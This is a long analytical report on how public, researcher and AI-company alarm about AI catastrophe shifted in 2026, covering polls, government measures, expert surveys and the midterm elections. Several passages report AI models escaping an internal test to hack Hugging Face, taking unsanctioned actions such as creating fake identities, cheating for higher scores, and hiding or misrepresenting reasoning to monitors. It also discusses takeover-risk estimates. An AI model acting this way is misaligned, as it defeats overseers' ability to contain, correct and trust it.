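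All these interviews took place within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether any increase lasted into November or December. After 2023, Americans' general concern lasted but their concern about extinction dipped, so that precedent doesn't settle the question. The best test would be for Pew Research Center, Gallup and YouGov to repeat their long-running questions, because each asked them in the spring or early summer of 2026, just before the warnings.

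### Who was listening?

Worry about catastrophe was common among supporters of both parties. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Equal shares of the two groups called that outcome almost certain.

Harris and Trump voters differed more about what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause and 28% wanted to keep building more powerful AI. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% and 40%, although Trump himself had dismissed warnings about threats to human existence. Fortune reports that he resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

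His position may have made Republicans more relaxed about AI's pace. Democrats gave almost the same answer to AP-NORC in September as to YouGov in May, but the Republican figure was 14 points lower. If each poll included at least 400 Republicans, the margin of error for that difference would be about 7 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. A general difference between the pollsters should have affected Democrats as well, but AP-NORC and YouGov may differ in how they treat independents who lean towards a party, which could explain some of the gap. The result is at most a hint that the September debate made opinion more partisan, continuing the trend since 2023.

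Fortune reports that people under 30 expressed more concern about AI's speed than people aged 60 or older. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the magazine that his main concern was losing his job, but he also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots try to kill everyone. "People relate to that," he said. Long before September, popular films had shown people a version of what the company heads were describing.

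The warnings came from American companies and employees, but they had an audience in Britain too, where YouGov reported growing worry the same week.

The alarm visibly reached politicians. Berkowitz described "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" within four days of the resignation. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" on AI until mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime were in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Republicans and Democrats in Washington were debating how to combine safeguards with competition against China.

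In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party, and 39% trusted neither, as Labow reports. Asked about Trump's handling of AI, 31% approved and 67% disapproved. The interviews ended the day before he signed an accord with AI companies.

### What governments did by December

The table lists the main responses between September and early December 2026. Two of them came from the United States, where the largest AI companies are based.

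| Date | Response | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | None unless it becomes law |
| 29 September | White House accord | Companies promise safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Countries and companies promise testing and shared alerts | Voluntary |
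| 23 November | Appeal by the UN secretary-general | Global framework for AI risks within a year | None |
| 30 November | Proposal by the British prime minister | International agreement that humans must keep control of AI | None yet |

The White House accord is the most definite of the voluntary measures because it has deadlines. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anyone will soon be able to check whether the companies met these deadlines, but missing them would not break the law.

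The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Trump also signed an executive order that day. The order does bind federal agencies, but according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it tells them to use the new term and leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

The accord resembles the part of Amodei's plan that companies could carry out on their own. Amodei and Altman had offered outside evaluators access two and a half weeks earlier. The accord does not give officials the power to block a model that fails its tests, which Heck had requested. It also does not require slower development. That is consistent with the position of Trump, who accepted more scrutiny of AI companies but rejected the slowdown their leaders had called for.

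Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. Casar since seems to have moved towards a narrower ban. In November he called banning recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress.

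The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections gives such proposals a better chance of a hearing from January 2027. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

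International agreement was in one respect weaker than in 2023, when the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Park declaration. Neither joined the six countries, including France and Canada, that signed the Paris Call. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each company could decide when testing was appropriate.

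António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks and to back it with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can pressure governments but cannot make them agree, and a framework that binds the leading developers would need the cooperation of the United States and China.

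British Prime Minister Andy Burnham sounded more alarmed than most heads of government. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

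Burnham did not promise a British AI law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Labour had won an election more than two years earlier on a promise of binding rules, but its government was still putting other steps first, much as Sunak had in 2023.

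## Did the people who study and build AI become more alarmed?

AI researchers as a whole did not become more alarmed when ChatGPT appeared. The typical researcher gave the same chance of catastrophe in 2023 as in 2016, but expected human-level AI much sooner. Staff at the leading AI companies did become alarmed, mostly in 2026. The views of company heads are harder to judge, because what they said about regulation often suited their business.

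### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In 2016, 2022 and October 2023, it surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the second and third surveys.

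In each survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". But because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, many could have raised their estimate from 1% to 4%, or from 10% to 20%, without changing the median.

The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answers changed a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median date as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. Nearly all of that shift came after the 2022 survey. Before ChatGPT, some researchers had moved their forecasts later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016, and their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

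Researchers therefore came to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more likely to end in disaster. This is odd if they believe safety research needs time, but it makes sense if they think the danger depends on how people build AI rather than when.

Wording affected the answers at least as much as the events of 2023 did. The survey's median date for when machines could take over every occupation was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for every task, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Differently worded questions about catastrophe also produced different answers in 2023.

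| What respondents estimated, October 2023 | Median (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's long-run effect is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5 | 9 |
| AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity | 5 | 16.2 |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5 | 14.4 |
| The same outcome because humans can't control AI | 10 | 19.4 |

Kestin and Soares, who used the second question with their Harvard audience, report that 1,321 researchers answered it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the figure for the next 100 years. Logically, the estimate in the last row should not be higher than the one in the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But different people answered each question, and naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Americans likewise reported more concern about extinction when YouGov named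 AI as a cause.

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. For example, if 80% of researchers said 5% and the other 20% said 61%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. People can quote the median to show that researchers are calm, or that share to show that they are frightened.

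About 21% of invited researchers took part in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts counts about 700 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. People who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, but so may people who are excited about it. A bigger problem for comparing the years is that the 2022 survey recruited from two publication venues and the 2023 survey from six. If researchers in the newly added fields were less worried, including them could have hidden a rise in worry among the rest.

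Researchers' support for precautions grew more than their fear. The share who thought society should give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Much of this increase came before ChatGPT's release, as with the British public's wish for contingency plans.

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Unless the new survey reached an unusually worried group, opinion has moved considerably towards caution.

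A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. It includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

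In the next wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median superforecaster gave 70%. These figures are compatible with a 5% median for the worst outcomes, because a disaster of that size is far less severe than extinction.

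### Where experts are calmer than the public

The best comparison of experts with the public is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It compares the views of 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of about 1,000 US-based experts, whom Pew found mainly through AI conferences.

| View | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
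|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56 | 17 |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 |

Experts were much calmer than the public about AI in daily life and its effects on jobs and the country. But both groups doubted that AI would be good for news or elections, and similar shares wanted more control over AI and more regulation, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Heavy users of AI similarly expect larger benefits than non-users do, but most still want stricter rules.

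People who work on AI chose the field and earn a living from it, which would make them more hopeful even if they knew nothing special about its effects. They may also be right about those effects. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it predates the security incidents of 2026.

### What Altman and Amodei asked for

Company heads' public positions on regulation changed more than researchers' estimates of the risk. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous", and he asked for light rules that would not slow American companies down.

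A month later, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", an essay that comes close to defending normalization. He wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started and felt much less strange than one might expect. In his account, society would absorb the change as people were amazed by each new ability and then took it for granted, so that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes".

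Altman had not announced a solution to the danger he described in 2023. The essay still listed alignment as a problem to solve before superintelligence became widely available. Politics and competition therefore explain his new position better than a change of belief does. By 2025 the White House wanted American dominance in AI, and a licensing system would have delayed OpenAI's products.

His return to caution in 2026 is harder to explain that way, because the president was the same and the delays slowed OpenAI down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when the company paused a training run in August, Altman wrote that it had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety work. But caution can also help a company commercially. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing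 for what could be record stock market listings, and had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were acceptably safe. A model that broke into another company's systems would threaten both goals.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more consistent. In July 2023 he told senators that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he asked for mandatory testing. In 2025 he opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). His call for a slowdown that September was thus a stronger version of a view he already held.

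Anthropic's conduct was less consistent. A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

Amodei's warnings have also matched his company's interests at times. He argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to keep safe because the developer can't withdraw them or update their safeguards. That is true, but Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competitors.

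A company's statements are better evidence of what it believes when they cost it money. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety limits. Anthropic had given up business for its position, and within hours its competitor OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports.

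### The case for staying calm

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most influential argument that alarm is mistaken. They accept that AI may eventually change society as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades.

They distinguish what AI can do from what people do with it. A new method first has to become a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and companies have to reorganize their work, rewrite their rules and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little until owners redesigned the whole building around it. Adoption is even slower where an error could kill someone, as in medicine, because hospitals and regulators demand evidence first.

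The same distinction explains why they are calm about catastrophe. They think an AI system becomes dangerous through the power people give it, not through intelligence alone. A company that finds a system unreliable in minor tasks has good reason not to trust it with major ones, so failures should appear while they are still small. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example against hackers, than restrict who can build powerful models, because restrictions would concentrate power and probably fail.

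In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also caution readers who had warmed to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them, since the argument never depended on models ceasing to improve. Someone reassured by a weak release will presumably lose that reassurance after a strong one, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view should hold after either.

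Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argues that most people have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions against what happened. The table gives some of his examples.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
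| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the hours a person needs | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

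The last forecast comes from a later AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median answer was wrong by about 28 years. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. People would have forecast well by assuming that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This weakens the charge that company leaders exaggerate what their models can do, though they could still be wrong about extinction.

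Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined predictions for 2025 from an online survey about AI and found that the median forecasts were mostly close to what happened. The respondents probably followed AI more closely than the public does.

Todd's results also support Narayanan and Kapoor in one important respect, because AI capabilities improved quickly while the economy as a whole changed slowly, as they would predict. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and there were none. Revenue is an exception. Customers were already paying the two companies at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, which suggests that AI is spreading faster than electricity did.

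The harder problem for their argument is that some dangers don't depend on society adopting AI. The agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so no hospital or bank had first decided to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that companies tightened their safeguards afterwards, which is how they expect companies to respond to small failures. That is reassuring only if the next failure is also small, and Todd's forecasts don't show whether it will be.

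### Alarm inside the companies

Insiders began warning more loudly months before the resignation of September 2026. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported a round of warnings prompted by models that could build complex products and improve them without human help. It also noted that the subject received little attention in the White House or Congress. Company staff were thus alarmed before officials in Washington became alarmed again.

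In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Few people from the leading labs had signed the 2023 pause letter. The new statement made a smaller request, for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt, but so many signatures still mark a change in what employees will say in public.

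One signatory, Stephanie Chan, has worked in AI for a decade and says she is surprised every few months, however often she revises her predictions. Her experience fits a pattern in which each improvement is larger than the last. If people simply got used to the latest models, those who work most closely with them should be the hardest to surprise.

Security incidents made the concern more concrete. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face hack had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about building larger models safely. In September, a researcher named Marks said, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune,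 2026). If that is accurate, inexperience and lack of information don't explain the alarm.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Training by trial and reward had taught models to cheat for higher scores, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

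Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit anyway.

Paul Christiano gave the starkest public warning that month. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and humans would be unable to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to Wells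 (2026), in *Driverless*. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Christiano has become much more worried. In 2023 he published an estimated 22% chance of an AI takeover, with no three-year limit. This estimate is not strictly comparable with his earlier one because it assumes that nobody slows development, but the rise is large. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that he attributed his concern partly to recent events, calling the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" to people who followed the field closely.

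Geoffrey Hinton told the audience at lectures he hosted that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He had already been expressing alarm since leaving Google in 2023.

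Other insiders have given high estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who is sceptical of such claims, cites estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The estimates cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

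They also come from people who chose to speak. Journalists seek out frightened employees, and a researcher who thinks the risk is 1% has little reason to announce it. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) reports that anonymous staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC the extinction warnings were vague about how a catastrophe would happen. No survey of randomly sampled employees shows which group is larger. The 1,171 signatures and Mills's two dozen sources at least show that alarm extends well beyond a few dissidents.

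University researchers seem to remain more reserved. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic who attended an AI safety event that October attributes this to the "AI winters", periods when the field lost its reputation after promising too much. Academics learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. Yet hardly any would now name a concrete task that they are sure AI won't manage soon. Some told the author that AI would soon surpass humans at every cognitive task, but they seemed to be living as before.

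## Has worry about AI changed how people vote and act?

American voters acted on some of their worries about AI in 2026, mainly by rejecting data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. Fear of catastrophe had little visible effect on how they voted, and it stopped few of them from using chatbots.

### Where voters rank AI

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open question, which Gallup (2026) worded in July as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In every month from April to September 2026, 1% or fewer named the advancement of computers or technology, according to Gallup's running table of results, *Most Important Problem*. The share worried about AI may be a little higher, since someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "jobs".

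Other pollsters found slightly more voters who put AI first. Jain reports a June poll by the magazine The Argument. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports the New York Times and Reuters polls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports the NBC News poll.

| Date (2026) | Pollster | What respondents named | Share naming AI (%) |
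|---|---|---|---|
| April–September | Gallup | Most important problem facing the country today | 1 or less (all technology) |
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument | Their two top issues | 6 |
| October | New York Times/Siena | Most important issue in deciding their vote | Under 0.5 (AI or data centres) |
| October | Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the US today | 3 |
| October | NBC News | Most important issue facing the country | 3 (AI data centres only) |

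The three October polls followed September's warnings, so a month of alarming news had not made AI a leading issue. AI may still influence more votes than it did in 2024. Hashim and colleagues write that it affected almost nobody's vote that year, though they cite no poll from the time. Changes between 0% and 3% are also hard to track, because a 3% share in a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about one point.

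A question that accepts only one answer also makes most issues look unimportant, because an issue that everyone put third would score zero. The economy came first in the New York Times/Siena poll with 22%. In the same pollster's survey of battleground states, fewer than 1% named AI, but AI still ranked above crime, gun policy and racism.

### How someone can expect extinction and rank it low

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, those who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank it among their top two issues. Of all voters polled, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two. The remaining 2% or so were about 7% of those who expected extinction (2/27). Among the other 73% of voters, about 5% put AI in their top two (4/73). These figures are rough because of rounding.

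Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned it.

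A voter may also care about an issue and find that it doesn't help in choosing a candidate. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to score every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. NOTUS found a wider split in members' general attitudes to AI. But if Newsweek's scores are right, voters who feared an AI catastrophe had little reason to prefer either party, unlike voters angry about a nearby data centre.

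### Afraid of it and using it

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Of these, 53% said somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about the gap between public fear and behaviour.

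The 53% is a share of all adults, while the 85% is a share of users only, so the two groups might not overlap much. But if users were as likely as everyone else to expect destruction, at least 38% of users held both views (53 + 85 − 100).

Chatbot use has risen since 2024. The share of workers who use AI in their jobs also rose, from 16% in 2024 to 21% in early 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Among adults who do not use chatbots, 60% say it is because they are not interested. Some people may be avoiding AI on principle, but overall use has still grown.

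Continued chatbot use is weak evidence of how frightened people are. One person who gives up a chatbot loses its help without changing the risk of extinction, so even a terrified person could reasonably keep using it. SmarterArticles is therefore too quick to treat continued use as a sign that belief in that risk does not move people.

### What candidates campaigned on in 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI was a major subject of advertising. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Democratic campaigns and their allies had spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, Newsweek reports, and Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran advertisements against data centres or the technology industry. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics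 on which Democrats spent advertising money, ahead of crime. Republicans joined in as well. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centres. (Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.)

These campaigns were mostly about money and power. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown said Senator Jon Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Both challengers won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and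 Georgia.

Candidates of both parties also campaigned on job losses and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might kill everyone, but Hashim and colleagues mention it as a curiosity among many advertisements about tax breaks and bills.

### Votes on data centres

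The clearest case of people acting on a worry about AI was a set of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. By Reason's count, voters sided against data centres in 39 of them. In the election guide *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts 40, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

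Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so the record overstates how much of the country would vote the same way, though probably not by much. In a Gallup survey that May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

Reason describes electricity prices as voters' main concern about data centres, and others complained about water. A resident could vote for a local ban while thinking AI harmless, or even while hoping to use more of it. These votes therefore show a change in behaviour, but most of it is a response to the nuisance the industry creates rather than to the dangers of AI.

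### Did AI decide the election?

In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said AI data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, Gage reports. In the NBC poll in October, 3% named them as the most important issue. The two results are compatible because voters in the exit poll were asked about data centres by name and could call any number of things a major factor.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed having a data centre built in their community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for them at least, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

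Other evidence conflicts. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were AI boosters, but it doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, so it's unclear whether boosters lost more often. Reason, which argues that data centres did matter, concedes that Democrats who emphasized them in advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that all candidates had turned against data centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult seats may have been more willing to try the subject.

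The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Transformer's writers are more cautious. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, because Democrats won in too many places, including Kansas and Texas, for any single issue to plausibly explain it, and few voters had named AI as their main concern. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) thought AI had probably contributed to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption.

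WilmerHale calls AI newly prominent in the campaign, which doesn't explain why people voted as they did. Its main forecast, that Congress will investigate AI companies more, depends on which party controls the committees and would hold even if AI had changed no votes.

### How the industry and its critics fared

According to Gage, super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules or less power for AI companies. Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the industry's main network, Leading the Future. Its main opponent, Public First, got $40 million from Anthropic for its nonprofit arm, so AI money also funded much of the safety side.

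Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races, and all of them lost. It spent the most on Graham in South Carolina, between $3.2 million and $4.8 million depending on the count. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in races where the cryptocurrency and AI industries' combined money could have made a difference, most of it went to losing candidates.

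Public First's record suggests that a candidate's party predicted the result better than their allies in the AI debate did. The group supported candidates of both parties who favoured AI safety. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. In one Florida district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

Two other groups attacked 11 politicians friendly to the industry, and all 11 lost. Gage warns against reading much into that, because most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. One target, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his defeat. A single race is weak evidence, but politicians may still respond to the groups' perfect record. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than they did.

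### Protests and signatures

Few people have marched about the dangers of AI. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people walked through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SmarterArticles reports that PauseAI, one of the organizers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said each of its protests was bigger than the last, though the movement is still very small. Demonstrators also marched in San Francisco that July, and others protested against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, two weeks before the midterms.

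Signing a petition is easier than marching, so petitions attract more people. The 2023 pause letter collected 31,810 signatures, and 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Both totals are small compared with the tens of millions of Americans who, polls suggest, think AI may destroy humanity.

### Is the fear shallow, or is there nothing to do?

SmarterArticles argues that if a majority firmly believed AI would probably destroy humanity, that belief would normally produce campaign groups, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters. On this view, agreeing with that prediction is more like agreeing that the sun will one day burn out than fearing a diagnosis. Answers also depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In a YouGov poll, 53% of adults said that destruction was likely. Eight months later, 27% of registered voters told The Argument that extinction was likely.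 The populations and wording differed, but firm beliefs should not produce answers that vary so much.

People may instead be afraid but see no useful way to act. The Next Web reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same about companies developing it responsibly. People also can't vote on whether OpenAI trains its next model, whereas someone in Ohio who wants to stop a data centre can vote against it and win.

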